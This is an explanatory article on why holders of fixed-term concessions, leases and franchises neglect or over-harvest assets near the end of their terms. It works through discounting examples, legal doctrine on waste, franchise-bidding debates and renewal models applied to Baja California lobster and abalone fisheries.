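# Asset run-down near the end of concessions, leases and franchise terms

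## Why a fixed term changes how an asset is looked after

Asset run-down happens when someone who controls an asset for a fixed term looks after it less well, or takes more out of it, because the term is ending. The holder might be a logging company with twenty years in a state forest, a rail operator whose contract ends on a set date, or a tenant with a flat until June. Money spent on the asset in the last months will mostly benefit the next holder, and the current holder loses any value left in it.

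Every concession, lease or franchise has a holder, the person or firm that controls the asset for the term, and a grantor, the owner or public authority that grants the right and gets the asset back. A concession is a fixed-term right to extract a resource or run a piece of infrastructure, such as a company's right to collect tolls on a motorway for thirty years. The World Bank's guide for governments, *Concessions Build-Operate-Transfer (BOT) and Design-Build-Operate (DBO) Projects*, describes infrastructure concessions as arrangements in which the company operates the assets, invests in them and earns most of its revenue directly from the public, while the authority keeps ownership. At the end of the term, everything goes to the authority, including equipment the company bought.

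A lease is a right to use someone else's property for a fixed term in return for rent, as when a farmer rents a neighbour's field for five years. Property lawyers distinguish it from full ownership because a lease is certain to end, while full ownership could in principle last forever. CALI's *Temporal Sharing of Land*, an American teaching text, calls an interest that could last forever a fee simple.

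The word "franchise" has two meanings. A public franchise is a fixed-term right to supply a public service in one area, such as running a city's trams. The English economist Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, cites the old charter of the Berlin Tramways, under which the company's poles, wires, waiting-rooms on city land and even patents passed to the city without charge when the contract ended. A business franchise is a fixed-term right to run an outlet under another company's brand, such as a burger restaurant. Under the American federal rule, which the eCFR's *Disclosure Requirements and Prohibitions Concerning Franchising* (2007) reproduces, an arrangement counts as a franchise if the operator trades under the franchise seller's trademark, the seller has significant control over the operator's methods or gives significant help with them, and the operator must pay the seller for the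 right.

Handback is the return of the asset when the term ends, as when a toll company gives a motorway back to the ministry. Residual value is what the asset is worth at handback, such as the price a leased car would fetch on the day the driver returns it. Run-down means maintaining or investing less, or extracting more, than a permanent owner would, because the right is ending. A driver runs down a leased car by skipping the last oil change, knowing that any engine trouble will be somebody else's problem.

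### How long the terms are

Term lengths vary widely. *Natural resource use with limited-tenure property rights* (Costello and Kaffine, 2008) collects examples from resource concessions around the world, and the World Bank's infrastructure figure is at the long end of their range.

| What the holder may do | Length in years | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 3–5 | Namibia and Zambia 3, Tanzania 5 |
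| Fish | 1–20 | Philippine milkfish fry 1–5, Cambodian giant catfish 2, new transferable quotas in the United States 7–10, Mexican abalone and lobster 20 |
| Graze livestock | 3–33 | United States 10, New Zealand 3–33 |
| Log | 10–40 | Indonesia 10–25, Peru and Ghana 40 |
| Run infrastructure | 25–30 | Typical for a utility or transport concession |

Some governments now grant much longer terms. Indonesia's special economic zones can grant 80-year land titles for industry and tourism, compared with a typical 25 years elsewhere in the country, according to the Center for Global Sustainability (2026).

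According to the World Bank, concessions run for 25 to 30 years because the company needs at least that long to recover its major initial investments. A term of that length makes the holder willing to build the asset, but it doesn't determine whether the holder will replace a worn part in year 27.

### Spending too little

Suppose repairing a farm's water pump costs 100 today and saves 30 a year in fuel for ten years, with the first saving a year from now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a sum due in one year is worth 1/1.05 of the same sum today, a sum due in two years 1/1.05², and so on. The ten savings are then worth about 232 today, so a permanent owner gains about 132 by making the repair.

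A holder counts only the savings that arrive before handback. With four years left, those savings are worth about 106, slightly more than the repair costs. With three years left, they are worth about 82, so the holder leaves the pump unrepaired even though nothing about it has changed.

A payment at handback can restore the incentive to repair. With two years left, the holder's savings from the repair are worth 56, which leaves a shortfall of 44 in today's money, or about 49 in two years' time. The grantor would get another eight years of savings from the repaired pump, worth about 194 at handback. Both sides gain if the grantor promises to pay any sum between 49 and 194 for a repaired pump.

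| Years left | Holder's savings, in today's money | Least payment at handback that gets the repair done | Most the grantor would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 106 | none needed | 152 |
| 3 | 82 | 21 | 174 |
| 2 | 56 | 49 | 194 |
| 1 | 29 | 75 | 213 |

The four-year cutoff depends on the repair and the discount rate. At 10%, four years of savings are worth only 95, so the holder needs five years left to justify the repair. Holders stop doing longer-lasting work earlier in the term. An improvement that costs 100 and saves 15 a year for twenty years is worth about 187 to a permanent owner at 5%, but a holder with eight years left will turn it down. New investment therefore tends to stop well before routine maintenance does.

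Pigou described the same pattern. He thought that because the effects of most upkeep wear off after a while, the loss is unlikely to be large in the early years of a long lease but may be very large in its later years, and throughout a short one. Given the terms in the table, the incentive to maintain an asset differs greatly between industries. A logging company with a forty-year concession would make the pump repair at any time in its first thirty-six years, while a hunting operator with a three-year block would not make it even on the first day.

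People who manage public contracts call the behaviour "sweating the asset", which the Global Infrastructure Hub's *Operations to handback* explains as getting as much value as possible out of the asset with the least possible maintenance. Practitioners told its researchers that this was not unusual, but the researchers found few projects that had reached handback, so the claim rests on practitioners' impressions rather than measurement.

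Holders sometimes skip the repair even though a payment somewhere between 49 and 194 would benefit everyone. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase observed that people who can bargain without cost will trade their way to the efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights to begin with, and Costello and Kaffine take this as one of their starting points. Run-down therefore requires both a holder with a short horizon and some obstacle to the bargain. One likely obstacle is that the grantor may be unable to tell a repaired pump from a neglected one.

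English landlords and tenants tried to write the bargain into farm leases. Pigou quotes a Yorkshire lease in which the landlord agreed to pay for capital put into the land during the last two years, at a figure that "two different persons shall deem reasonable". Parliament legislated for compensation to departing tenants in 1875, and in 1883 it forbade the parties to contract out. Penalties for returning land in bad repair were older and nearly universal. A penalty affects the holder's choice exactly as a payment does, though it changes who bears the cost. With two years left, a charge of 49 or more for an unrepaired pump gets it repaired.

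The size of the payment matters as well, and Pigou warned against basing it on what the tenant spent. A less effective repair might cost 100 and save only 12 a year for ten years. Those savings are worth about 93 today, so a permanent owner would not make the repair. But a holder with two years left who can reclaim the full cost at handback gets savings worth 22 today and a refund worth 91, or 113 in all, and so makes a repair that wastes money. Compensation therefore has to be based on what the work is worth to the person who gets the asset back. Even then, Pigou doubted that tenants would have as much incentive to invest as an owner, since they could claim only by leaving the farm, and a landlord who saw the improvements could raise the rent in the meantime.

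He also allowed for reputation, since a tenant known for leaving things in good condition will get the next lease more easily and on better terms. He did not think this had much effect, because years may pass between one contract and the next.

### Taking too much

The other form of run-down is taking too much out of the asset. Trees, fish and soil fertility all grow back, and a permanent owner leaves part of the stock in place because next year's growth depends on it. Pigou noted that farmers near the end of a tenancy often took so much out of the land that yields stayed markedly lower for some years afterwards.

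In Costello and Kaffine's model, a permanent owner, whom they call the sole owner, keeps the stock at the size where one more unit left unharvested would grow at the rate of interest. In a smaller stock, an extra unit left in the water earns more than money in the bank, and in a larger stock it earns less. For spiny lobster, they use an intrinsic growth rate of about 34% a year, which is how fast a very small population would grow. At an interest rate of 5%, the owner of a stretch of sea that can support 1,000 tonnes of lobster leaves about 426 tonnes in the water each year. This stock grows by 83 tonnes a year, which is the annual catch.

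A holder who is certain to leave does the same until the last year, because up to then the lobsters are still a better investment than the bank. In the last year the calculation collapses. Any stock left on the final day is worth nothing to the departing holder, so the holder takes the 426 tonnes along with the 83, about six times an ordinary catch. (The paper's main subject is a holder who can win a new term by leaving enough behind, which changes the sum.)

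The temptation to overharvest at the end of a term is stronger when the stock grows slowly. In this model the final harvest is 1 + 2/(r + i) times an ordinary one, where r is the growth rate and i the rate of interest. For abalone, a shellfish with a growth rate of about 6%, the final harvest is about nineteen times the usual one. The model assumes that every animal is equally profitable to catch, however few remain. In a real fishery the last ones are expensive to find, so some would presumably survive. A logging company could not fell a whole forest in one season, so it would probably start earlier and spread the excess over several years.

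### Would a permanent owner have done the same?

Courts faced this problem long before economists modelled it. The common law of waste lets someone who will get land later sue the current holder for lasting damage to its value. H2O's *Present vs. Future*, a chapter from an open property-law casebook, mentions depleting natural resources and wearing out buildings without repairing them. Lawyers call active destruction voluntary waste and neglect permissive waste, a distinction close to the one between taking too much and spending too little.

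In *Rufus Norris v. John W. Laws et al* (1909), a North Carolina widow held a sixty-six-acre farm for life, after which it would go to her first husband's father. A life interest has no fixed end date, but it is as certain to end as a lease. According to the father's witnesses, she and her second husband sold 58,800 feet of lumber and ten or twelve carloads of cordwood, let the buildings decay, and spent the proceeds on the second husband's land. She had told the father that she meant to have the timber while she lived, "as she could not use it after she was dead". The couple's witnesses said the clearing was for farming and had made the land more valuable.

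The jury found waste. On appeal, the state's supreme court agreed that a jury should judge such conduct by what a prudent farmer would do "under the circumstances, if owner of the fee", that is, as permanent owner. But it ordered a new trial, with two judges dissenting, because the trial judge's instructions had assumed that timbered land was worth more than cleared land, a point on which the witnesses disagreed. This mattered because a permanent owner might have felled the same trees if clearing improved the farm.

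The permanent owner is a good benchmark because, as Righetti and Schremmer (2022) write in a footnote, a full owner who wastes property "suffers its own sins". Owners who neglect a roof pay for it themselves, in later repairs or a lower sale price, so they have reason to weigh the future properly.

The same yardstick also separates run-down from sensible savings. If the pump were instead at a gas field that will be empty in two years, the repair would still cost 100 but could save only 56, so even a permanent owner would skip it as part of a sensible winding-down. A farm tenant with two years left who skips the same repair is running the asset down, because the pump has ten useful years in it. The maintenance budgets would look the same in both cases, so a fall in spending near an end date is weak evidence of run-down unless one also knows how much longer the asset could have been useful.

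Some lawyers think the permanent-owner test, at least in its modern form, is too generous to the person in possession. *Misconstruing Melms*, a comment in the George Mason Law Review, objects to judging alterations purely by whether they increase wealth. It argues that the next person to get the land is entitled to receive it as promised, even if what was promised is eccentric or inefficient. A grantor who wants an old orchard back as an orchard has a fair complaint against a tenant who replaced it with a profitable car park, but the test will miss that complaint unless the imagined owner is that particular grantor.

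Passing the test does not mean that a resource is safe, either. Costello and Kaffine point out that a private owner's discount rate may differ from society's, and that harvesting a slow-growing species to extinction can be profitable. Abalone that multiply at 6% a year at best are a poor investment for an owner who can earn 7% elsewhere. That owner would clear the beds at once even with no end date, and a fixed-term holder who cleared them would be doing the same.

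## The view that the end date causes run-down and longer rights cure it

The oldest explanation of run-down is that holders neglect or strip an asset because their right expires too soon, and that a longer or permanent right would stop them. Adam Smith gave the classic version in Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that a farmer who pays a fixed rent may put money into improving the land, because he can sometimes expect to recover it with a profit before the lease expires.

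French law at first protected tenants against the landlord's heirs and any buyer of the land for only nine years from the start of the lease. When Smith wrote, it had recently extended the protection to 27 years, which he thought "still too short to encourage the tenant to make the most important improvements". A simple calculation supports his view for lasting improvements. At a 5% discount rate, a drainage scheme that costs 100 and permanently adds 6 a year to the farm's income is worth 120 to a permanent owner. The first 27 years of that income are worth only about 88, so a tenant would reject the scheme even on the first day of the lease.

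Smith gave as much weight to the security of a lease as to its length. In many parts of Europe a new owner could legally evict a tenant before the lease was up, so a tenant with a long lease might hold the land only briefly. English tenants had been safer since about 1500, when a new legal action let them recover the land itself and not just damages. Smith believed this security, along with the respect English farmers enjoyed, had done more for the country's greatness than all its regulations of commerce.

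But Smith did not think permanent ownership was enough. Great landowners held their estates for ever but seldom improved them, because they spent on ornament and had no patience for small savings and small gains. He told his readers to compare the old estates with the small properties next to them. His ideal holder had secure possession, some capital and a close interest in the returns.

### Forests that regrow more slowly than concessions expire

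Two centuries later the same argument became a leading explanation of tropical deforestation. Repetto (1988), in *The Forest for the Trees?*, summarised a ten-country study that he and the economist Malcolm Gillis published as a book. Governments were granting logging concessions for 25, 20, 10 or 5 years, and sometimes for a single year, while a tropical forest needs several decades between harvests. Indonesian rules required loggers to wait 35 years before cutting a tract again, but the standard concession lasted 20. In the Malaysian state of Sabah, half of all timber leases ran for 21 years, most of the others for 10, and one in twenty for just a year.

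A company on such terms will never harvest the trees it leaves standing, so it has little reason to protect them. Logging in Sabah destroyed or badly damaged between 45% and 74% of the trees the loggers did not take. Indonesian companies often made a second cut long before the forest had recovered, to take whatever they could still sell before the concession expired. Repetto wrote that a second cut within five or ten years of the first leaves the forest almost worthless, and that the forest may not regenerate.

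Governments kept terms short to stop companies from collecting concessions and leaving them unused, and because newly independent states saw the old concessions of up to a century as relics of colonial rule. Foresters proposed terms of at least 70 years, enough for two cutting cycles. Repetto admitted that loggers had practised little conservation under the long pre-war concessions, which counts against the proposal.

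Longer concessions still end, and a company in year 65 of a 70-year concession is in much the same position as one in year 15 of a 20-year concession. To avoid this, Repetto proposed a rolling term. The government would review the company every five years and, if it had followed the rules, extend its concession by five years, so that a compliant company would always have 20 or 30 years left. He warned that the Philippines had found such schemes hard to police.

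Repetto's evidence cannot show how much of the damage came from the length of the term. The same governments charged far less for timber than it was worth, and he blamed these low charges for the rush to log. Companies that could make large profits by cutting quickly might have done so under longer concessions too.

### Posner and Williamson on public franchises

The dispute over public franchises began with natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve an area more cheaply than two, as with water pipes or cable television. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a natural monopoly does not need a regulator to set its prices, because the city can auction the right to serve it and choose the firm that offers the lowest price. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) traces the idea to the English reformer Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 imagined companies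 bidding to clear London's cesspools for two pence a week per house.

In *The Appropriate Scope of Regulation in the Cable Television Industry* (1972), the lawyer Richard Posner proposed that cities award cable franchises to the firm promising the lowest rates, and keep the terms short. Under a long contract, the company will ask for new terms when circumstances change, and Posner did not trust a public agency to bargain well with other people's money. Under a short contract, the city can refuse to renegotiate and wait for the next auction.

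Short terms bring back Smith's problem, since cables outlast the franchise. Posner proposed a clause obliging the holder to sell its plant to the next winner, if the winner wanted it, at original cost less depreciation. This is a direct alternative to long rights, because a holder who can sell an improvement at a fair price does not need to stay long enough to recover its cost. If a holder spends 100 on the ten-year pump repair two years before handback, the next winner pays 80, the cost less two years' depreciation. That is well above the 49 needed to get the repair done.

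The economist Oliver Williamson thought this was too optimistic. His reply, *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), made two main points, which he developed in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

One difficulty was that nobody can measure residual value well. Records of what a holder spent are easy to distort, depreciation rules are ambiguous, and accounts don't show whether an investment was a good one. In the pump example, the payment at handback could be too low or too high. A pump that mechanics have greased every month and an identical one that they have ignored for two years have the same original cost and age, so the next holder pays the same price for both and the departing holder earns nothing for the greasing. A holder that owns its own repair firm could do the 100 job and bill itself 150. It would get back 120 at handback, worth about 109 today, and so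 profit from a repair that saved no fuel.

Williamson also argued that much of what makes a network run well is its staff's knowledge of the equipment's quirks and their experience of working together. Posner had considered only the physical plant. A new winner can buy the cables, but the staff may not want to move, so the present holder has an advantage at each auction that has little to do with how good its offer is.

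Williamson's example was Oakland, California, which in 1970 invited bids for a 15-year cable franchise and promised it to the firm that bid the lowest monthly fee for basic service. The city and the winner then argued over price, quality and the pace of construction. Oakland had the right to acquire the system and pass it to another operator, but never did so. Williamson acknowledged that one city's experience was not conclusive, and Posner had acknowledged that franchising might turn out to be costly.

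*Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract*, a study of London Underground's power network, found that competition for the contract worked well and that Oakland's problems did not appear. But the contract was for thirty years, so it is better evidence for auctioning long rights than for auctioning Posner's short ones.

### Why a holder who may be replaced invests too little

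Williamson made his argument without a formal model, and he left open how much a holder would underinvest and what a government should do about it. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out both questions in *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity* (1987).

Their model has two periods. In the first, a single firm runs the service, at a cost of

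C₁ = β − e₁ + i²/2

Here β is the firm's underlying cost level, which is low for a good firm and high for a bad one, e₁ is the effort its managers put into cutting costs, and i is the amount of investment, which costs i²/2 in money. In the second period the government either keeps this firm or replaces it with a rival. The cost is then

C₂ = β − e₂ − αi if the holder stays,

C′ = β′ − e′ − kαi if the rival takes over.

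Each unit of investment cuts the holder's later costs by α, and a fraction k of that saving passes to a rival. k is 1 for a water main that anyone can use, and 0 for knowledge that only the present holder's staff have.

The regulator sees only the total cost in each period. A high first-period cost, C₁, might mean a bad firm, lazy managers or heavy investment, and the regulator cannot tell which, so it cannot pay for investment directly. It can only offer a contract in which the firm bears a share K of its costs, where K is 0 if the regulator reimburses everything and 1 if the price is fixed. It also announces in advance how much better a rival must be to take over.

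Now consider the holder's choice. One more unit of investment costs i today, and the holder bears K₁i of that. Next period it saves α, of which the holder keeps K₂α, but only if it is still there. If the chance of staying is p, and a sum next period is worth δ times the same sum today, the holder invests until the two sides balance:

i = p × δα × K₂/K₁

The right amount to invest in a water main is i = δα, because someone benefits from the saving whoever runs the service. If the firm's share of costs is the same in both periods, the holder invests only the fraction p of that amount, where p is its chance of staying. With α = 10 and δ = 0.9, the right investment is 9 units, which costs 40.5 and saves 90 in the next period. A holder with a two-thirds chance of staying invests 6 units, spending 18 and saving 60. One with a one-in-ten chance invests 0.9 units and spends about 0.4.

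In the equation, the regulator can raise investment in two ways, and Laffont and Tirole's best policy uses both. The first is to reimburse more of the firm's costs early on and let it keep more of its savings later. In the example, letting the firm keep 50% of its savings early and 75% later would restore the full 9 units. But a firm that gets half its costs back has less reason to control them, so the regulator goes only part of the way. The second is to raise p by letting the present holder keep the franchise even against a rival that would be somewhat cheaper.

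In the version of the model that Laffont and Tirole solve most fully, this protection is greatest for the weakest holders. Without it, a strong holder would still invest nearly the right amount because it expects to win the next term, while a weak one expects to lose and would invest almost nothing. The public gets better upkeep but keeps worse operators for longer.

The remedy also depends on the kind of investment. If the regulator can see how much the holder has put into a water main, it can require the right amount, and the best policy is to treat holder and rival equally. If the investment is in know-how that cannot pass to a rival, the holder invests the right amount without being required to, because the know-how is lost to everybody when the holder leaves. In that case Laffont and Tirole would favour the rival in the contest. Their case for protecting the present holder therefore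 rests on Williamson's point about measurement, not his point about know-how.

They also ruled out one alternative, which is to fine a departing holder if its successor's costs turn out to be high. They argued that such a fine might fall due five or ten years after handback, and that the successor and the regulator could doctor the accounts to collect it. They conceded that ruling this out affects their results for assets that pass to a rival. A government that could inspect a water main properly at handback, and charge for neglect, would have less need to protect the holder.

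The model does not support a permanent right for every holder either. Setting p at 1 would produce full investment but give up the chance of finding a cheaper firm, so the best value is usually between 0 and 1. Even so, Laffont and Tirole were pessimistic about replacing holders in industries with large investments, because replacement is most attractive when the assets pass easily to a newcomer, and in those cases the regulator should make it harder.

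### What permanent rights give up

The main objection to longer rights is that they weaken public control. A city that can never take its water system back loses its strongest threat against a bad operator and the chance to look for a better one. In *Investment, Re-procurement and Franchise Contract Length in the British Railway Industry*, Affuso and Newbery (2000) write that governments must periodically put rail franchises out to tender to keep operators from becoming "sleepy monopolies". They also found that British train operators on shorter contracts invested more, the opposite of what the case for longer rights predicts.

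Defenders of long rights reply that a city gives up very little by adopting permanent rights, because competition at the end of a term is often a formality. By one count that Crocker and Masten cite, only 7 of 3,516 American cable communities had failed to renew with the existing operator. Williamson thought politicians would not allow open competition anyway, and pointed to a bill, already passed by the United States Senate, that would have given existing cable operators a "substantial preference".

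This reply damages the rest of the defenders' case, though. In Laffont and Tirole's equation, a holder who is almost sure to stay has a p close to 1 and invests almost the right amount. If cable operators nearly always kept their franchises, the official end date can have done little to discourage them from investing. If such a franchise is effectively permanent, as defenders can argue, then operators already have the longer rights proposed as the cure, and any remaining neglect must have another cause.

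Supporters of longer rights have a better answer on public control, because a government can regulate an operator without threatening to replace it. American cities in the nineteenth century gave gas, water and tram companies franchises of 20 to 50 years, according to research by George Priest that Crocker and Masten describe. Cities tried writing more and more detailed contracts, and when these failed they turned to looser agreements that council committees or arbitrators could adjust. Commissions with continuing powers over utilities followed in the early 1900s. Williamson favoured this kind of continuing supervision where the plant is durable and specialised and the future is hard to predict. But it relies on regulators, whose failings had attracted Posner to franchise auctions.

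Companies can also compete just once, at the start of a concession. Repetto wanted governments to auction logging concessions where they knew enough about the timber, and to charge much higher annual fees for the area a company held. The fees would discourage companies from hoarding forest, which short terms were originally meant to prevent.

All of this assumes that governments will honour the long rights they grant. Repetto noted that multinational companies had become wary of long timber contracts because so many governments had cancelled them after a change of regime. A company that expects to lose a 70-year concession after ten years has the same incentives as one with a ten-year concession. Smith made a similar point about tenants whom a new landlord could evict.

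Repetto himself did not recommend permanent private rights to natural forests. Brazil had transferred forest land to private owners on a large scale, and many of the big investors it attracted sought quick or speculative gains, partly because of government subsidies. He preferred to return forests to villages and local governments with long traditions of using them, because these communities would still be there when the trees had grown back.

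## The view that conditional renewal makes a fixed term safe

Repetto's rolling term would have rewarded a logging company's good conduct with a longer term. Conditional renewal offers a similar reward but keeps the end date fixed. The grantor announces at the start that it will consider a new term only if the asset meets a stated condition when the old one ends, so the holder can still lose the chance of renewal by letting the asset deteriorate near the end.

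Costello and Kaffine worked out when the prospect of renewal is strong enough to make the holder of a fixed term harvest exactly as a permanent owner would. They found that this can happen even if renewal is uncertain. The grantor can then keep the power to take the resource back, which it would give up by granting permanent rights.

### The choice in the last year

In their model, one holder has sole use of a renewable stock, such as fish or trees, for T years and may take as much as it likes. The grantor sets a target for how much must remain after the last harvest of the term. A holder that leaves less gets no new term, while one that leaves enough gets another T years under the same rules with probability θ. The holder estimates θ from how the grantor has behaved before. The model also uses the growth rate r and the discount factor δ, which is what one unit due in a year is worth today.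 A δ of 0.97 corresponds to an interest rate of about 3%.

The stretch of sea in the earlier example can support 1,000 tonnes of lobster, and r is 0.34. If δ is 0.97, a permanent owner leaves 455 tonnes in the water each year and catches the 84 tonnes they add by growing. (The earlier figures of 426 and 83 assumed 5% interest.) Suppose the grantor makes 455 tonnes the target for a 20-year concession.

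As before, the holder matches the permanent owner until the last year, whatever it plans to do then. The last season starts with 539 tonnes in the water. The holder can take 84 tonnes and qualify for renewal, or take all 539. Qualifying means forgoing 455 tonnes that season.

In return it gets a chance of a new term. Twenty yearly catches of 84 tonnes are worth about 1,282 tonnes at the start of that term. If the holder keeps qualifying, more terms may follow, each with probability θ after the one before and worth 0.97²⁰, or 0.544, times as much. Together the terms are worth 1,282/(1 − 0.544θ), or 1,761 tonnes if θ is 0.5. The new term is a year away and has an even chance of happening, so today the prospect of it and any later terms is worth 0.97 × 0.5 × 1,761, or 854 tonnes. That is more than 455, so the holder leaves the lobsters in the sea.

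The same calculation gives the opposite result for abalone, which has a growth rate (r) of 0.06. In an area of the same size, a permanent owner leaves 242 tonnes in the water and catches 11 tonnes a year. For a holder with an even chance of renewal, the prospect of new terms is worth only 112 tonnes today, so the holder takes everything.

Costello and Kaffine call these two courses stewardship and mining, and they prove that no other plan can be best. A holder that will miss the target gains nothing by missing it narrowly, so it may as well strip the stock. A holder that meets the target starts its next term in the same position as before, so it makes the same choice again. Meeting the target in the first term and stripping the stock at the end of the second is never the best plan, because if stripping is worthwhile then, it was already worthwhile at the end of the first term, twenty years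 earlier.

Setting the cost of qualifying equal to the value of the chance gives the lowest renewal probability at which the holder chooses stewardship:

θ = 2(δ − 1) / [(δ − 1 − rδ) + δᵀ(δ − 1 + rδ)]

The result does not depend on the size of the area. For a 20-year lobster concession, the numerator is −0.06 and the denominator is −0.3598 + 0.544 × 0.2998, or −0.1968. The ratio is 0.305, which Costello and Kaffine report as 31%. For abalone, the denominator is −0.0729 and the ratio is 82%.

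| Length of term | Lowest chance of renewal that protects lobster | Lowest chance that protects abalone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 87% | 99% |
| 10 years | 43% | 89% |
| 20 years | 31% | 82% |
| 40 years | 22% | 75% |
| Extremely long | 17% | 68% |

The abalone holder is harder to deter from running down the stock because the stock is so large compared with the catch. The 242 tonnes it must leave behind equal 22 years of ordinary catches, compared with little more than five years for the lobster holder. A higher interest rate makes deterrence harder. At a δ of 0.95, a 20-year abalone concession prevents run-down only if the holder is at least 96% sure of renewal.

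A lobster holder who puts the chance of renewal above 87% will look after the stock even on a one-year permit. If the holder puts it below 17%, no term is long enough to prevent run-down, because a longer first term only postpones the last year, when the holder faces the same choice. Even if the next term were practically permanent, it would be worth about 2,810 tonnes, and a 17% chance of getting it a year later is worth no more than the 455 tonnes already in the water.

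In Laffont and Tirole's model, a holder with a slightly smaller chance of staying invests slightly less, but here the holder's behaviour changes abruptly. An abalone cooperative that is 83% sure of renewal harvests like a permanent owner, while one that is 81% sure leaves nothing. This happens partly because the renewal target is all-or-nothing. Costello and Kaffine suggest that a renewal probability that rose gradually with the remaining stock would change the numbers but not the broad conclusions.

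The stock's starting condition makes no difference in this model. If a previous holder has overfished the area, a steward and a miner will both stop fishing until the stock recovers, and they will behave differently only in the last year.

### Where to set the target

If the grantor wants the holder to harvest the same amount as a permanent owner would, it has to set the renewal target at the stock that owner would leave. If the target is lower, a holder who is unsure of renewal has reason to take more in the last year than the owner would, because it can still qualify for renewal and any regrowth may benefit someone else.

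Raising the stock target for renewal can leave a smaller stock. Suppose a one-year lobster permit has a 90% chance of renewal if the holder meets the target. At a target of 455 tonnes, the holder complies, because the future catches are worth about as much as 580 tonnes caught today, which is more than the 455 tonnes it must leave in the sea. If the grantor raises the target to 700 tonnes, the future catches are worth only about 491 tonnes, because a stock that large grows by only 71 tonnes a year. The holder would have to leave 700 tonnes in the sea to get them, so it takes the whole stock and gives up the permit.

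Lowering the target stock, by contrast, can make a weak concession work. Costello and Kaffine show that some target is always low enough to make the holder want renewal, because leaving a small stock costs little and preserves the chance of a whole new term. A grantor who cannot promise renewal with 82% confidence could therefore ask abalone divers to leave fewer animals. The bed would end each term with some abalone, though fewer than a permanent owner would leave.

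### Lobster and abalone in Baja California

Costello and Kaffine compared their results with two real fisheries off the Pacific coast of Baja California, Mexico, where village cooperatives with 20-year concessions over areas of sea catch both lobster and abalone. Lobster catches had stayed high, and in 2004 the Marine Stewardship Council, which sets standards for fisheries, certified the lobster fishery as sustainable. Legal abalone catches had fallen steadily. We would expect this contrast from the 31% and 82% figures. The Fish Site's *MSC Re-certification For Red Rock Lobster* reports that the lobster fishery was later certified again, over a larger area.

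The authors call the match "loosely consistent" with their theory, but the case is weaker than that, partly because the abalone decline doesn't fit the predicted pattern. A holder who means to strip the stock would take ordinary catches for nineteen years and then, with these numbers, about 23 times as much in the twentieth. *Cambios históricos en las poblaciones de abulón azul y amarillo* (Vega García, 2016) reports that abalone catches have instead been falling since a peak in 1950, despite strict rules. The fall was also uneven between species and regions, which suggests that other causes were at work. Revollo Fernández and Sáenz-Arroyo (2012) interviewed three generations of abalone divers, searched historical reports, and found that both the catches and the animals had become smaller. They estimated that the shrinking had cut the abalone's capacity to reproduce by about 70%.

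The dates do not fit well either. Costello and Kaffine trace the concession system to 1936, but Cunningham's case study for the Environmental Defense Fund, *Catch Shares in Action* (2013), dates the present area concessions from 1992. If that is right, none of them had reached its last year when the model appeared in 2008. In 2012 the government renewed them for another 20 years. Abalone fishing continued, and Mexico Daily Post's *Abalone fishing season begins in Baja California* (2026) reported a new season opening that January.

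Cunningham also writes that the cooperatives hold their rights with "a strong assumption of renewal". If their divers put the chance of renewal above 82%, the model predicts good care of both species, and something else must explain the state of the abalone. Poaching is an obvious candidate, because the illegal abalone catch in 2005 was about 27% of the official one and the model doesn't include outsiders. The government also restricts the cooperatives' own fishing by setting a catch limit for abalone and a limit on lobster traps every year.

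A further difficulty is that the two species share a concession. Cunningham describes each area as a 20-year right to lobster and other bottom-dwelling species, and a cooperative that lost it for stripping the abalone would presumably lose the lobster as well. Suppose an area could support 1,000 tonnes of each, with a tonne of either worth the same. Meeting both targets would reduce the last year's catch by 697 tonnes, and by the formula's logic the break-even chance for the pair would be 39%, far below the 82% for abalone alone. The risk of losing the lobster would therefore help protect the abalone. A grantor could deliberately protect a slow-growing species this way by putting it in the same concession as a fast-growing one.

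Garcia Pantoja (2025), in *El manejo eficiente de los derechos de uso territorial para la pesca*, compared different kinds of fishing right using dive surveys made between 2022 and 2024 at 32 kelp-forest sites along about 800 kilometres of the peninsula. Nineteen sites lay in long concessions, five in areas with a single two-year permit, and eight in areas where concession and permit holders overlapped. The weight of abalone per square metre was over 150 times higher in the concessions than elsewhere, and the weight of lobster was 8 to 90 times higher. The permit and mixed areas had almost none of either.

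With a two-year term, the formula requires a 77% chance of renewal for lobster and 97% for abalone, so one would expect empty permit areas if holders doubted they would stay. But the concessions also had patrols day and night, while the permit areas had few or none, and Garcia Pantoja's data cannot separate the effect of the patrols from that of the length of the right. Most permit areas were also in the north, near Tijuana and Ensenada, though she argues that latitude alone cannot explain the gap because both species live naturally in the middle of the coast she studied. She says the concessions last ten years, whereas Cunningham says twenty.

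### When the fish cross the boundary

The single holder in the model owns all the fish it leaves in the water, but lobsters and tuna move between areas, and groundwater flows under property lines. Quérou, Tomini and Costello (2022), in *Limited-tenure concessions for collective goods*, model a resource divided into areas, each with a different holder, where a share of every area's stock moves to the others each year. The grantor is certain to renew a concession if its holder has kept the stock at or above the target in every year of the term.

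Under these conditions, a permanent right no longer protects the resource. An owner who leaves a tonne in the water keeps only part of what it grows into, and the neighbours catch the rest. In the lobster example, suppose eleven identical areas lie along a coast, each with room for 1,000 tonnes, and a tenth of the stock in each moves away every year and spreads evenly over the other ten. The best amount to leave in each area for the coast as a whole is still 455 tonnes, but a permanent owner of one area leaves only 286. If 30% moves away, the owner catches everything in the area each year and relies on lobsters that move in from the other areas.

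A holder on a fixed term faces the same temptation, and whether it complies depends on the length of the term. The condition in the paper is

δx* − e* > (1 − δᵀ⁻¹)(δx̄ − ē)

The left side is the gain from complying. The target e* is 455 tonnes, which grows to a stock x* of 539 by the next season. Those 539 tonnes are worth 523 today, so the gain is 68 tonnes a year. The right side is what a holder gets by ignoring the target while the neighbours respect theirs. The holder leaves ē each year and finds x̄ the next. If 30% of the stock moves, ē is zero and x̄ is the 162 tonnes that arrive from next door, worth 157 today. The bracket containing T reflects how much of that income the holder can collect before the grantor evicts it.

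With a 10-year term, the right side is 38 and the holder complies. With a 20-year term, the right side is 68.9, just above the 68.1 on the left, and the holder strips the area.

| Share of the stock that moves away each year | What a permanent owner of one area would leave | Longest term on which holders comply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 286 tonnes | 73 years |
| 20% | 76 tonnes | 34 years |
| 30% | none | 19 years |

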